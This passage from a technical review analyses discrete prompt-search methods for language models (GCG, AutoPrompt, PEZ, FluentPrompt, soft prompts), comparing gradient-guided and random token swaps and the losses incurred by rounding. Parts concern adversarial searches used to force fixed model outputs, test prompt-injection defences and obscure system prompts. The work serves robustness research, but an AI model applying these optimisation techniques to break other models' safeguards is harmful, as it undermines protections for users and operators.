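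AutoPrompt checks the tokens with the best gradient scores at one position by running the model on each, then keeps the one with the lowest true loss. *PromptCOS* (2025), a method for detecting copied system prompts, searches the same way and stops when a full pass over the positions brings no improvement.

GCG considers all the positions at once. One step goes as follows:

1. Run the model forwards and backwards once to get the one-hot gradient at every position that may change.
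2. At each position, shortlist the $K$ tokens with the lowest entries.
3. Draw $B$ swaps at random from the shortlists. Each swap changes one token.
4. Run the model on each of the $B$ new prompts and compute its true loss.
5. Move to the prompt with the lowest loss.

As Li and colleagues write the algorithm, each iteration ends by moving to the best new prompt even if the current one is better, so the loss can rise from one iteration to the next.

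A common GCG setting is 20 positions, $K=256$, $B=512$ and 500 steps, which takes 256,000 runs of the model. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are two million possible single swaps at each step. GCG uses the gradient to narrow these to 5,120, then draws 512 of them without regard to their scores. The gradient therefore only determines which quarter of a percent of the vocabulary GCG considers at each position.

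### What the checks achieve without the gradient

Steps 3 to 5 work even if the scores are worthless. Suppose that 1% of all swaps would lower the loss. A batch of 512 random swaps then contains at least one of them with probability

$$1-0.99^{512}\approx 0.994.$$

If 1% of random swaps are useful, a batch of 512 candidates has about a 99% chance of containing at least one, so a gradient that doubled the share to 2% could hardly improve on that. Doubling the share matters more when useful swaps are rarer or the batch is smaller. If only 0.1% of swaps are useful, it raises the probability for 512 candidates from 40% to 64%. With 64 candidates, going from 1% to 2% raises the probability from 47% to 73%.

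This calculation ignores the size of the improvements, but it shows why GCG's results are hard to interpret. A search with large batches can do well with a good gradient, a poor one or none, at least until useful swaps become rare.

### The predicted ranking against the true one

Li and colleagues compared the gradient's ranking of tokens with their ranking by true loss. They ran GCG for 100 steps on a prompt with a single changeable token. At every tenth step, they took the 64 tokens that the gradient ranked best and ranked them again by true loss. This gave 640 pairs of ranks. The agreement between them was 0.044, on a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation.

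Their measure, the concordance correlation coefficient, is twice the covariance of the two lists, divided by the sum of their variances and the squared difference between their means. If both lists contain the numbers from 1 to 64, they have the same mean and variance, and the formula reduces to the ordinary rank correlation. The correlation between two random orderings of 64 items has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{63}$, or 0.126, and averaging over ten independent pairs reduces this to 0.04. So the value of 0.044 is compatible with both no relation and a true correlation of 0.12. The uncertainty may be larger, because a search over one token can easily return to a token it has already visited, which would make some of the ten snapshots identical.

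### Penalising distant tokens

The linear prediction favours distant tokens, whose true effect it predicts worst because the Taylor remainder can grow with the square of the distance. Li and colleagues therefore add a penalty to the score:

$$E_v\cdot g_i+\lambda\,\|E_v-E_a\|.$$

With $\lambda=10$, the agreement between the predicted and true rankings rose from 0.044 to 0.285, far outside the range expected by chance if the snapshots are independent.

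In the two-dimensional example from the first section, the current token is at $(1,0)$ and the gradient is $(0.5,-1)$. The predicted changes are −1.5 for the candidate at $(0,1)$ and −5.5 for the one at $(-4,3)$. Their distances from the current token are 1.41 and 5.83, so a distance penalty with weight $\lambda$ above about 0.91 puts the nearer candidate first. *TAO-Attack* (2026) describes a related problem, which is that the inner product mixes up a swap's length and its alignment with the gradient. Ranking by angle alone also puts the nearer candidate first here, because its cosine with the downhill direction is 0.95 and the other's is 0.84. The two corrections differ when a distant token lies exactly in the downhill direction, because only the distance penalty counts against it.

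Li and colleagues also tested whether a search does better when it draws high-ranked tokens from the shortlist more often, rather than drawing uniformly. The table shows the average final loss on Llama-2-7B with 64 candidates per step.

| Score | How candidates are drawn | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient (plain GCG) | Uniformly | 0.350 |
| Gradient | High ranks favoured | 0.347 |
| Gradient with distance penalty | Uniformly | 0.309 |
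| Gradient with distance penalty | High ranks favoured | 0.268 |

All the versions except plain GCG also skip prompts they have already tried. Li and colleagues estimate from reruns of a related version that chance changes such an average by about 0.006. So following the gradient's own order within the shortlist did not help, while following the penalised order did. This result matches the agreement figures, and it is better evidence than they are because it comes from full searches with 20 changeable tokens.

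In the published pseudocode, the penalty only reorders tokens that the gradient has already shortlisted. Reordering them would not affect a uniform draw from the shortlist, but the loss fell to 0.309. Skipping repeated prompts is unlikely to explain the drop, since only about 6% of GCG's evaluations were repeats. Perhaps the code that produced the results applies the penalty before shortlisting.

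It is also unclear why the penalty works. Li and colleagues attribute the gain to the linear prediction being more accurate at short distances. But once a search has found a good prompt, most swaps make it worse, and tokens close to the current one may simply do the least damage. Distance would then predict the true ranking even without the gradient. Ranking the shortlist by distance alone would show how much of the 0.285 comes from this effect, but Li and colleagues don't report that test.

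The penalty also grows with the arbitrary scale of the embeddings, while the one-hot gradient doesn't depend on that scale. Li and colleagues used $\lambda = 10$ for every model, so their correction is stronger in some models than in others.

The improved method has almost no advantage with larger batches. With 512 candidates per step, plain GCG reached a loss of 0.247 and the full improved method reached 0.244, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Checking eight times as many swaps made up for the gradient's poor ranking, but each search took 49 minutes instead of 7.

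### Gradient-chosen against random candidates

Pandya, Labunets and colleagues (2025), in *May I have your Attention?*, replaced the gradient's shortlist with a random one and left the rest of GCG unchanged. They were studying defences against prompt injection, in which text that a model reads contains instructions it should ignore. For each of 50 examples, they searched for 20 tokens that make the model produce a fixed word. The guided search drew its 512 candidates from the 256 tokens ranked best by the gradient at each position, and the unguided search drew them from 256 random tokens at each position. Both started from the same random tokens, ran for 500 steps and chose among the candidates by true loss.

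For each example, Pandya and colleagues subtracted the unguided search's lowest loss from the guided search's lowest loss, so a negative difference means the gradient-guided search did better. They repeated the comparison with up to five random starts per example and averaged the results.

| Runs averaged per example | Mean difference | Standard deviation over 50 examples | Standard error of the mean |
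|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0.7 | 8.4 | 1.2 |
| More | −0.1 | 3.5 | 0.5 |
| Most | −0.2 | 2.5 | 0.35 |

The standard errors were calculated for this report by dividing each standard deviation by $\sqrt{50}$. Pandya and colleagues conclude that the gradient adds little, and that any large difference in a single run comes from the starting tokens and other random choices. The average loss curves of the two searches also stayed close together throughout, so the gradient gave no obvious advantage even early in the search.

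With a mean of −0.2 and a standard error of 0.35, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.9 to 0.5. A true advantage of 0.9 would make the target about 2.5 times as probable, which would be useful to many searchers. The experiment is therefore too small to rule out a modest average benefit on this task, though it does rule out a large one. Reducing the standard error to 0.1 would have taken about 625 examples with the same spread.

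The spread also fell more than expected from averaging five runs. If the runs were independent and equally variable, averaging five would reduce a standard deviation of 8.4 to about 3.8, and reducing it to 2.5 would take about eleven runs. A few extreme results probably dominated the single-run comparison. Counting how often each search won would have been less sensitive to them than comparing average losses.

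The models also limit what we can conclude. The experiment copied the evaluation of two defences that train a model to resist such text. This training may well change the loss around a prompt, so the gradient might do better on an ordinary model. Pandya and colleagues blame the target loss, and got better results when they first minimised a loss on the model's attention weights. That stage also used a gradient to propose swaps, but they didn't compare these proposals with random ones for the new loss.

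### Where the useful swaps are in the ranking

In *ADAPT*'s feature visualisation experiments, a token's rank within the gradient's top 1,024 hardly affected the probability that it would help, but it did affect how much it was likely to help. GCG keeps only the best swap in each batch, so it benefits more from an occasional large improvement than from many small ones. A rank correlation weights every rank equally, so it can largely miss this effect.

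*ADAPT* also tried 64 swaps to which the model assigned high probability as continuations of the text. Many of the swaps that helped ranked near the top by gradient, but another group ranked near the bottom. The low-ranked tokens were mostly punctuation and formatting. GCG would never have tried them, so its first cut by gradient can exclude useful tokens.

Across the whole vocabulary, more of the improving swaps in *ADAPT* had good gradient ranks than bad ones. This is the most direct evidence in the three studies that the first cut does better than chance.

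Chance still has a large influence on the outcome. *ADAPT* tested GCG on 50 mostly difficult features, running it three times from each of two starting prompts, one written by the model and one made of random tokens. The prompt written by the model was the better start in 62% of cases. Runs from the same start had a median spread of 0.20, which came only from their random draws. Someone who compares two search methods by running each once can therefore easily mistake luck for a difference in method.

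### How the results fit together

The three studies are compatible if the gradient separates a shortlist from the rest of the vocabulary fairly well but orders the tokens within it poorly. Li and colleagues measured agreement only among the 64 best-ranked tokens. Those tokens all have similar scores, so even a score that is useful across the whole vocabulary can seem uninformative among them.

A simple model shows how large this effect can be. Suppose that, over a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, the score and the true effect of a swap are jointly normal with a correlation of 0.16. The correlation among the 64 tokens with the best scores is then only about 0.044, the value that Li and colleagues found. But these tokens are on average half a standard deviation better than random ones. The best of 512 candidates from such shortlists would be about 3.5 standard deviations better than the average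 token, compared with 3.0 for the best of 512 random candidates. A random search would need more than 2,500 candidates per step to do as well.

Real effects on the loss are probably not normally distributed, and the measured 0.044 could as easily be zero, in which case the shortlist may be no better than a random one. The model shows only that the shortlist can be useful even when the correlation among the top tokens is near zero. The difference between 3.0 and 3.5 is also small enough that Pandya and colleagues' experiment might have missed it, because their results varied so much from run to run.

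Whether the gradient beats chance also depends on the objective. *ADAPT* maximised the activation of a feature, while Pandya and colleagues minimised the loss on one fixed word. Geisler and colleagues scored whole answers and found that gradient-chosen swaps did better than random ones. When Nikolaou and colleagues recovered prompts from internal vectors, trying tokens in the gradient's order was far faster than in random order. So the gradient can clearly beat chance on some objectives, but the evidence that it does so on the target loss is weak.

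### What a noisy score is worth

GCG doesn't need an accurate gradient. It checks every candidate, so a bad suggestion only wastes one run of the model, as long as the batch also contains a good one. Zhao and colleagues count one forward and one backward pass for the scores, compared with 512 forward passes for the checks. If a backward pass takes about as long as two forward passes, computing the gradient takes about as long as checking three extra random swaps. The gradient is therefore worth computing if it raises the share of useful candidates by more than about 0.6% in relative terms, for instance from 1% to 1.01%. None of the studies could have detected a benefit that small.

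The argument is weaker for small batches. A search that checks only five candidates per step would use 60% more compute per step if it also computed a gradient. To make up for this, the gradient would have to raise the share of useful candidates by 60%.

Ciosek, Felicioni and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction*, provide good evidence that the checks make up for errors in the scores. They fitted a linear regression to predict the gradient from a model's hidden state, which let them skip the backward pass. They then used exact and predicted gradients in two kinds of robustness test, GCG and a single step in embedding space with no check or second attempt. The table gives the success rates, in percent, on one benchmark.

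| Model | One step, exact | One step, predicted | GCG, exact | GCG, predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 12.6 | 6.8 | 5.0 | 4.4 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 24.5 | 11.6 | 49.4 | 50.9 |
| Llama-2-7B | 18.6 | 15.4 | 17.2 | 19.4 |

Without checks, the predicted gradient was about half as successful as the exact one on two of the models. With checks, it did as well as the exact one, within the margin of error. But the predicted gradient was informative, because Ciosek and colleagues trained the regression on gradients from earlier searches. They also tried random strings, which mostly did much worse, but they didn't compute each string's loss or try to improve it. So their experiment doesn't show whether random candidates would have done just as well after the same checks.

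Skipping the backward pass made their GCG 1.5 to 3 times as fast, so the gradient must have taken a large share of the time in their setup. Computing it doesn't always take as little time as the count of 512 passes suggests.

There are other quick ways to score candidates besides the gradient. Zhao and colleagues drew candidates with the gradient, computed their losses on GPT-2, a far smaller model, and tested only the most promising ones and a small random sample on the target model. With Llama-2-7B, a step took 2.6 seconds instead of 9.2, and the success rate rose from 69% to 81%. When Li and colleagues tested this method, it was again faster but reached a higher loss than plain GCG (0.421 against 0.247, with 512 candidates). The two groups measured success differently, and only Li and colleagues compared final losses, so it isn't clear whether the smaller model's ranking makes the search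 better or only faster.

### Searches that do without the gradient

Rando and Vaiter (2026), in *On the Hardness of Junking LLMs*, searched without a gradient for unreadable sequences that make a model begin its answer with a given text. Their method goes through the positions in order, tries five random tokens at each one, and accepts the best if it lowers the true loss. With sequences of 100 tokens and 100,000 evaluations per search, it had a high success rate on several common models, so random proposals with a true-loss check can be enough. However, they didn't run a gradient search on the same task, so we can't tell how many evaluations a gradient would have saved.

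*ADAPT* directly compares GCG with BEAST on a harmless task. BEAST builds a prompt from left to right, adding tokens that the model considers probable and keeping the best results. GCG reached the higher activation on 56.4% of 486 features. It did better in the early layers of the network, while BEAST was slightly ahead in the last ones. This compares gradients with model predictions rather than with random choice, and the two methods also checked different numbers of candidates. *ADAPT*'s own method uses both sources of information and got the best results. It starts with a search like BEAST's, then mixes gradient-based swaps with swaps from the model's predictions, and it beat GCG on 70.4% of the features.

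*Elicitation without Backpropagation* (Baker, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) compared GCG with a method that never computes a gradient through the transformer. The tests used small transformers trained on sequences made up of two symbols and generated by known random processes. The new method samples the processes that the model has learned, then searches for a prompt that would make the model's predictions follow the process most likely to produce the desired output. GCG was competitive or better on the simpler process, and on one of the tasks with 50-symbol prompts for the more complex one. The new method was much better on the more complex process when prompts had only six symbols.

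With two symbols and six positions, there are 64 prompts, and each has six neighbours that differ from it by one swap. A search can check all six at every step, and then it doesn't matter how well the gradient ranks them. If GCG checked them all and still missed the best prompts, the cause must have been its objective or getting stuck at a prompt that no single swap could improve.

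## What is lost when a continuous prompt is rounded to tokens

Token-swap search runs the model on real text at every step, so the loss it measures is always that of a prompt someone could type. Relaxation lacks this guarantee because it optimizes a continuous prompt. It computes a new gradient after every short step, so it largely avoids prediction error, the failure of one gradient to predict the effect of a whole swap. But it introduces rounding error, the change in loss when the continuous prompt is converted to text. The main methods trade off these two errors differently.

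### Free vectors

A soft prompt is the least restricted relaxation, because each of its vectors $p_1,\dots,p_m$ can take any value. The usual way to read one as text is to replace each vector with the nearest token:

$$\hat v_i=\arg\min_v\|E_v-p_i\|.$$

Training a soft prompt nearly eliminates the prediction error but does not reduce the rounding error. Patel, Wang and colleagues (2025) say in *Towards Interpretable Soft Prompts* that rounding a soft prompt to tokens loses all of the continuous prompt's improvement.

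At a minimum of the loss the gradient is zero, so a linear approximation predicts that rounding won't change the loss. The whole change comes from the Taylor remainder, and rounding moves every position at once. If each of $m$ vectors moves a distance $r$, the loss has curvature $h$ along each move, and the positions don't interact, the loss rises by about $\tfrac12 mhr^2$. With $h=0.5$ and $r=1$, rounding one vector raises the loss by 0.25, and rounding twenty raises it by 5.

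The nearest tokens do retain some information. In *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning* (2021), the five tokens nearest to a learned vector were usually related in meaning, and the class names were often among them. For a set of yes/no questions, about a fifth of which concerned nature or science, words like "science" and "technology" were frequent neighbours. But these keywords don't form an instruction. *Eliciting Textual Descriptions from Representations of Continuous Prompts* (2024) points out that interpreting vectors this way assumes each has its own meaning, which may be false if the vectors only work together.

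### Mixtures of tokens

A second relaxation restricts the vector at each position to a weighted average of token embeddings, $\sum_v \pi_v E_v$, where the weights $\pi_v$ are non-negative and sum to one. The possible weights form the probability simplex, and each corner puts all the weight on one token. The derivative of the loss with respect to $\pi_v$ is $E_v\cdot g_i$, which is the one-hot gradient computed at a mixture of tokens. Rounding keeps the token with the largest weight.

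An average of two tokens can have a much lower loss than either of them. Suppose the target is "fork" and one position of the prompt holds a mixture of "spade" and "rake", with a share $t$ of "rake". Let the loss be

$$\varphi(t)=6-20\,t(1-t).$$

This curve is invented. Each word alone has a loss of 6, which gives the target a probability of about 0.0025. The half-and-half mixture has a loss of 1, which gives a probability of 0.37. Gradient descent from either word moves toward the mixture, and rounding then returns the prompt to a single word with a loss of 6. If a third word, "compost", had a loss of 3, it would be the best single word, but minimizing the loss would still favor the mixture.

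Nothing in ordinary training prevents such a dip. The model received the embeddings of "spade" and "rake" many times, but never the vector halfway between them, so no training example corrected its output there. Patel and colleagues give this lack of training as one reason why rounding fails, and they expect the space between tokens to be jagged. But the loss can also dip where it is smooth. The curve above is a parabola, and its gradient predicts changes in the loss accurately over a fair distance.

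Wen and colleagues found evidence that freely optimised vectors can lower a loss without doing what the searcher wanted. They searched for prompts whose encoding matched a given image, gave them to an image generator that used the same text encoder, and scored how similar the new images were to the original. On one collection of images, PEZ's prompts of eight real tokens scored 0.697, while soft prompts of the same length scored 0.408. The soft prompts were worse on the other three collections too. They probably did worse because the image generator had been trained only on real tokens.

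### Sampling instead of averaging

In the example, the search fails because it minimises the loss of an average, which isn't the same as the average of the losses. If the model received "spade" or "rake" at random instead of their mixture, the expected loss would be 6 for every $t$, and the dip would disappear. The expected loss of a sampled token,

$$F(\pi)=\sum_v \pi_v\,\mathcal L(v),$$

is linear in the weights, so at least one single token minimises it and rounding to that token costs nothing. With several positions sampled independently, the same holds for each position in turn. The difficulty is that drawing a token is a jump, which has no useful derivative.

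Gumbel-softmax sampling replaces the jump with a steep slope. It adds random noise $G_v$ to the logarithm of each weight and applies a softmax with a temperature $\tau$:

$$y_v=\frac{e^{(\log\pi_v+G_v)/\tau}}{\sum_k e^{(\log\pi_k+G_k)/\tau}}.$$

The noise $G_v$ is drawn from the Gumbel distribution because token $v$ then has the largest sum $\log\pi_v+G_v$ with probability exactly $\pi_v$. As the temperature $\tau$ approaches zero, the weight vector $y$ becomes one-hot and the model receives a single token. At higher temperatures, it receives a blend of tokens. With two equally likely tokens, both get more than 5% of the weight in 90% of samples at $\tau=1$, but in only about 15% at $\tau=0.1$.

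Lowering the temperature shrinks the rounding error but brings back the prediction error, because the model's gradient is again taken at a point close to one token. The gradient with respect to the token weights also becomes noisy. When one token holds nearly all the weight, the softmax is almost flat and passes back almost no gradient, but it is very steep in the rare cases where tokens are nearly tied.

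Few published studies compare this method with others on ordinary tasks. Bo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt and Parameter Co-Optimization for Large Language Models*, tried Gumbel-softmax in a system where one model writes prompts for another. They report that it generally did worse than training the prompt-writing model directly on prompts that had led to correct answers, but they give no figures.

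### Taking the gradient at real tokens

PEZ keeps a continuous copy $P$ of the prompt but never evaluates the loss there. Let $\Pi(P)$ be the prompt in which the nearest token embedding replaces each vector. One step is

$$P_{k+1}=P_k-\gamma\,\nabla\mathcal L\big(\Pi(P_k)\big),$$

where $\gamma$ is the learning rate. The gradient comes from real text, but the step changes the continuous copy. A token changes only when the copy has drifted far enough for another embedding to be nearest.

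PEZ removes the rounding error because it computes every loss on real tokens. The prediction error remains because PEZ still uses the slope at the current token to choose which direction to move in towards another. Adding up gradients over many steps averages out some of the noise but can't correct a slope that points the wrong way.

On the spade-and-rake curve, PEZ can alternate forever between two equally bad words. The slope at "spade" is $-20$, so with $\gamma=0.01$ the continuous copy moves from 0 to 0.2, 0.4 and then 0.6, where the nearest word becomes "rake". The slope at "rake" is $+20$, which moves the copy back to 0.4, where the nearest word is "spade" again, and the cycle repeats. PEZ does compute the correct loss for each word, so a program that records the best prompt seen so far would keep any better one the search reached.

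An older approach rounds the prompt after every step, so any step too small to bring it closer to a different token is lost. On the same curve, with the same learning rate, the prompt would move to 0.2, round back to 0 and stay at "spade" indefinitely. It can leave only if a single step covers more than half the distance to the next token, which requires $\gamma>0.025$. Wen and colleagues observed this sensitivity to the learning rate in practice. They took their remedy from research on neural networks with binary weights, where optimisers that keep a continuous copy of the weights had replaced those that round at every step.

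### Adding noise

FluentPrompt, the method of Shi, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Human Readable Prompt Tuning*, also rounds at every step, but first adds random noise that could carry it out of a poor minimum:

$$P_{k+1}=\Pi\Big(P_k-\eta\,\nabla\mathcal E(P_k)+\sqrt{2\eta\beta_k}\;z\Big).$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, $z$ is Gaussian noise, and $\mathcal E$ combines the task loss with a penalty on text to which the model assigns low probability. An update of this form is called Langevin dynamics. The noise level $\beta_k$ falls from 1 to 0.0001 during the run, so the search explores widely at first and then settles. Like PEZ, the method has no rounding error but still has the prediction error.

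The experiments used GPT-2 Large, which has 1,280 numbers per embedding. With a learning rate of 1, the noise at each position shrinks from a length of about 51 at the start of the search to 0.5 at the end. In so many dimensions, a random move has to be roughly four times as long as the distance to a typical token before it changes which token is nearest. The noise therefore probably replaces tokens almost at random early in the search and leaves them unchanged near the end.

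Shi and colleagues tested the search with and without noise on three classification tasks. The noise made the prompts more varied, but its effect on accuracy was mixed. On news topics, it raised the average prompt's accuracy from 71.6% to 74.1% but lowered the best prompt's from 82.6% to 80.7%. On film reviews, both figures fell slightly. The higher average on news would be consistent with noise helping some runs escape poor minima, but one task out of three is weak evidence.

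Wen and colleagues compared the methods on GPT-2 Large with prompts of ten tokens. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Prompt | Film reviews | News topics | Product reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed template only | 80.8 | 58.3 | – |
| Rounding at every step | 87.6 | 74.4 | 87.8 |
| FluentPrompt | 88.3 | 74.6 | 87.4 |
| PEZ | 88.1 | 76.9 | 87.8 |
| Soft prompt | 93.4 | 92.8 | 94.7 |

On film reviews and news, PEZ kept a little over half of the soft prompt's improvement over the template. Poor search may not explain the whole gap, because even the best possible text may be worse than the best soft prompt. Ten tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 can store about 156 bits, while ten free vectors contain 12,800 numbers. On news, the gap shrank from about 16 points to 4 when the methods had only eight labelled training examples, and to 6 with sixteen. This may be because much of the soft prompts'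 lead comes from storing details of a large training set. But the searches with few examples also used three tokens instead of ten and placed them after the text, so the smaller training set may not be the only reason the gap shrank.

PEZ can also fail to improve accuracy at all. When Patel and colleagues tried it on yes/no questions with T5-small, accuracy stayed at the no-prompt level of 38%, while soft prompts reached 62%. The two figures add up to 100%, so the soft prompt may simply have switched the model from always giving one answer to always giving the other, but PEZ didn't find text that had this effect.

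### Soft prompts that round to any text

Methods that round only at the end assume that a vector and its nearest token do similar things. Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021) tested this assumption in *Prompt Waywardness* by trying to violate it as badly as possible. They hypothesized that for any model, task and text, some soft prompt rounds to exactly that text yet solves the task almost as well as the best soft prompt of the same length. The text may be irrelevant to the task or even contradict it. For instance, a soft prompt that makes the model classify a review's sentiment might round to an instruction to flip the sentiment.

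To find such prompts, they added a penalty to the ordinary training loss $\ell$ on the task:

$$\ell'(P)=\ell(P)+\frac{\gamma}{m}\,\|P-E(x)\|^2.$$

Here $E(x)$ contains the embeddings of the chosen text $x$, $m$ is its number of tokens, and $\gamma$ is now the weight of the penalty, usually 0.01. Each search started at the embeddings of the text and ran for 2,000 steps on GPT-2 Large. Of the 62 texts, 32 were instructions for unrelated tasks and 30 were random sentences from a large collection. The baseline was soft prompts of the same length, trained without the penalty. All results are averages over the texts and three random seeds.

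| Task | Accuracy, free (%) | Accuracy, with penalty (%) | Relative loss (%) | Word overlap with the text (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, 2 classes | 92.4 | 91.9 | 0.6 | 98.1 |
| Film reviews, 5 classes | 50.3 | 49.3 | 2.0 | 94.2 |
| News topics, 4 classes | 88.1 | 87.3 | 0.8 | 97.4 |
| Subjective or objective, 2 classes | 90.5 | 89.2 | 1.5 | 95.9 |
| Type of question, 6 classes | 88.0 | 86.0 | 2.3 | 86.1 |

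One continuous prompt that sorted news articles by topic rounded word for word to an instruction to draw a conclusion from two given facts. Another, for film reviews, rounded to a line of code that keeps a number within limits.

Khashabi and colleagues wrote five correct descriptions of each task. Soft prompts that rounded to these lost 1.6% of their accuracy on average, about the same as those that rounded to irrelevant texts. Overlap with the chosen text was below 60% for prompts of four tokens but nearly complete from about 14 tokens. Larger models lost less accuracy. For example, when sorting film reviews into two classes, the drop in accuracy was 1.2% for the smallest GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, and 0.2% for the largest, with 1.5 billion.

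The overlap is slightly short of the exact match that the hypothesis requires. In two of the printed examples for five-class film review classification, the first wrong word was "terrible", which is a class label in that task. These two prompts were 1.5 to 2.4 points more accurate than the ones that matched the text exactly. The rounded text can therefore contain some information about the task when the penalty allows mismatches.

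Rounding divides the space of vectors into regions, one for each token, and every vector in a region rounds to the same token. These regions are large in high dimensions, and the network can respond very differently to different vectors within one region. Khashabi and colleagues attribute these differences to the network's depth.

The experiment shows that the nearest token doesn't determine what a vector does. It is weaker evidence that the loss changes abruptly over short distances. With $\gamma=0.01$, moving every vector by a distance of 1 adds only 0.01 to the training objective, so the vectors could move some way from the text's embeddings with little penalty. The experiment was also designed to find the worst case, and the related neighbours in *The Power of Scale* suggest that ordinary soft prompts round to something less arbitrary.

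Khashabi and colleagues add that the problem extends to mixtures of tokens, since a mixture is also just a vector. In addition, a huge number of different weightings produce the same vector, because each position has about 50,000 weights but an embedding has only 1,280 numbers. The model's output is identical for all of these weightings, but the token with the largest weight may differ.

### Newer models

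All of these models belong to the GPT-2 family, and nobody seems to have repeated the experiment on a recent one. Later work has instead looked for better ways to turn soft prompts into text. In *Learning to Translate from Soft to Hard LLM Prompts*, Kongsomjit, Goyal and Whitehill (2026) trained a copy of Llama-3.1-8B to translate soft prompts into sentences. On tasks it hadn't seen, the soft prompts scored about 0.7 on a measure of overlap with the correct answers. The translations scored 0.22, which is 32% of the soft prompts' score. An earlier method, which elicits a description from the model's internal vectors, reached 13% of it.

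These figures reflect the limits of written instructions as much as the quality of the translation. On the training tasks, the original human-written instructions scored only about 0.2. A soft prompt evidently stores things that a description of the task leaves out, perhaps including the exact form of the expected answers, so even a translation that described the task accurately would not recover them.

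*Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026) found that a model's ability to describe a trained soft prompt also depends on context. When asked about the soft prompt in isolation, the model gave only a generic nearby token. When the soft prompt stayed in the setting it was trained in, next to two numbers to be added, the model could often describe the task correctly. *The Geometry of Prompting* (2025) offers a possible reason why single vectors are hard to read. Written instructions and examples changed sentence representations in the network's middle layers, while soft prompts acted mostly in later layers. *Prompt Obfuscation for Large Language Models* (2024) takes advantage of failed rounding, using soft prompts to keep a system prompt working while making its text nearly impossible to recover.

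### Recovering the prompt behind an image

*Prompt Recovery for Image Generation Models* (Williams, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2024) compared PEZ with several other methods on one harmless task. The study took 100 prompts that people had written for an image generator, produced ten images from each, and used every method to recover a prompt from each image. PEZ, GCG and a random token-swap search each ran for 3,000 steps. The searches maximised the similarity between prompt and image according to CLIP, a model that encodes text and images in the same space. Two other methods didn't search over tokens. BLIP-2 writes captions, and PRISM uses a language model to repeatedly revise a prompt after seeing the images that prompt produces.

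Williams and colleagues then generated new images from the recovered prompts. FID and KID measure how much two sets of images differ, so lower is better. The last column measures how similar the recovered and original prompts are in meaning, so higher is better.

| Prompt | FID | KID | Text similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 209.8 | −0.001 | – |
| PRISM | 262.0 | 0.0385 | 0.440 |
| BLIP-2 caption | 270.1 | 0.0489 | 0.397 |
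| PEZ | 280.4 | 0.0482 | 0.346 |

GCG and random search both did worse than PEZ on all three measures. GCG did about as well as random search, so the gradient's shortlist again hardly helped. Both got most of their improvement in the first 25 steps. PEZ improved more slowly and fluctuated widely, so its result depended on keeping the best prompt it had found.

The methods ranked differently on CLIP similarity. GCG scored slightly higher than PEZ, and all the searches scored higher than the captions, PRISM and even the original prompts, which were the correct answers. Rounding can't explain this, because these methods all evaluate real tokens. CLIP similarity was a poor proxy for the goal, and the method that optimised it hardest had no advantage.

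The ranking doesn't hold for language models either. Williams and colleagues note that GCG works in robustness tests of chatbots while PEZ doesn't, and they leave open whether the models or the shape of the loss causes the difference.

### Rounding gradually

A search over mixtures can instead round gradually, either by increasing a penalty on spreading the weight over several tokens or by lowering the temperature of Gumbel-softmax sampling. By the last step, nearly all the weight at each position is on one token, so the final rounding changes almost nothing. Some adversarial methods find effective prompts made of real tokens this way. Hu and colleagues' number-sequence experiment also gives some support to relaxation on a harmless task, since a search over token distributions reached a lower loss there than token-swap search.

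Gradual rounding guarantees that the search ends at tokens, but not that those tokens are good. Adding a penalty of $\lambda t(1-t)$ to the spade-and-rake curve gives a total of $6-(20-\lambda)\,t(1-t)$. As long as $\lambda$ is below 20, the minimum stays at the half-and-half mixture. Once $\lambda$ passes 20, the middle becomes a peak and the search moves to "spade" or "rake", whichever is nearer. Both have a loss of 6, while "compost" has a loss of 3. Whether a real search does better depends on how much weight the good tokens still have when the penalty starts to dominate. Increasing the penalty slowly helps if the loss of the mixtures still reflects the losses of their tokens, because the search can then shift weight to better tokens before the penalty dominates.

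### From tokens back to text

Even a prompt made entirely of real tokens can change in use, because the search works with token IDs but the user sends text, which the tokenizer splits again. For example, the tokens "gar" and "den" decode to "garden", which the tokenizer will probably encode as one token. The model then receives a different embedding, every later token moves one position earlier, and the loss that the search reported no longer applies. The last token of a prompt can also merge with the text that follows it. Some tokens represent only part of a character, and decoding them on their own can produce a placeholder symbol.

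Decoding a prompt to text and encoding it again can change its tokens, in token-swap search as much as in relaxation. The simplest precaution is to decode each candidate, encode it again and discard it if the tokens differ. Computing the loss on the re-encoded text instead keeps more candidates, but replacing one token may then change several. A search that does neither should at least recompute the final loss from the text.

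## How closely the losses of similar prompts are related

Token-swap search can succeed even with a poor gradient if neighbouring prompts, which differ in a single token, have similar losses. The search can then improve a prompt step by step by checking its neighbours. If neighbouring prompts have unrelated losses, finding a good prompt doesn't help to find a better one, and the search does no better than trying prompts at random. A search space is called more rugged the closer it is to this second case.

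Ruggedness depends only on the losses of real prompts, so the loss at points between two tokens' embeddings does not affect it.

### Correlation between neighbours

The idea comes from evolutionary biology, where Sewall Wright pictured evolution as movement over a landscape of fitness. A landscape in this sense has three parts: a set of candidates, a rule for which candidates are neighbours, and a score for each candidate. *Measuring the Evolvability Landscape to study Neutrality* (2007) describes the usual measure of ruggedness, which goes back to Weinberger. One walks at random from neighbour to neighbour, records the score at each step, and computes the correlation $\rho(k)$ between scores that are $k$ steps apart. The correlation length is

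$$\tau=-\frac{1}{\log\rho(1)}.$$

A longer correlation length means a smoother loss landscape. A correlation of 0.95 between the losses of neighbouring prompts gives a correlation length of about 19 swaps, and a correlation of 0.5 gives 1.4.

A standard toy model, the NK model, shows what makes a landscape rugged. Suppose the loss of a 20-token prompt is a sum of 20 contributions, one per position. Each depends on the token at its own position and on the tokens at $K$ other positions, and it takes an independent random value for every combination of those tokens. One swap then redraws $K+1$ contributions on average and leaves the others alone, so

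$$\rho(1)=1-\frac{K+1}{20}.$$

With $K=0$ the correlation is 0.95, and a search can optimise each position separately without getting stuck. The correlation falls to 0.75 with $K=4$ and to zero with $K=19$, because every swap then redraws the whole loss. Ruggedness in this model comes from interactions between positions, and a transformer's attention layers are designed to let positions interact.

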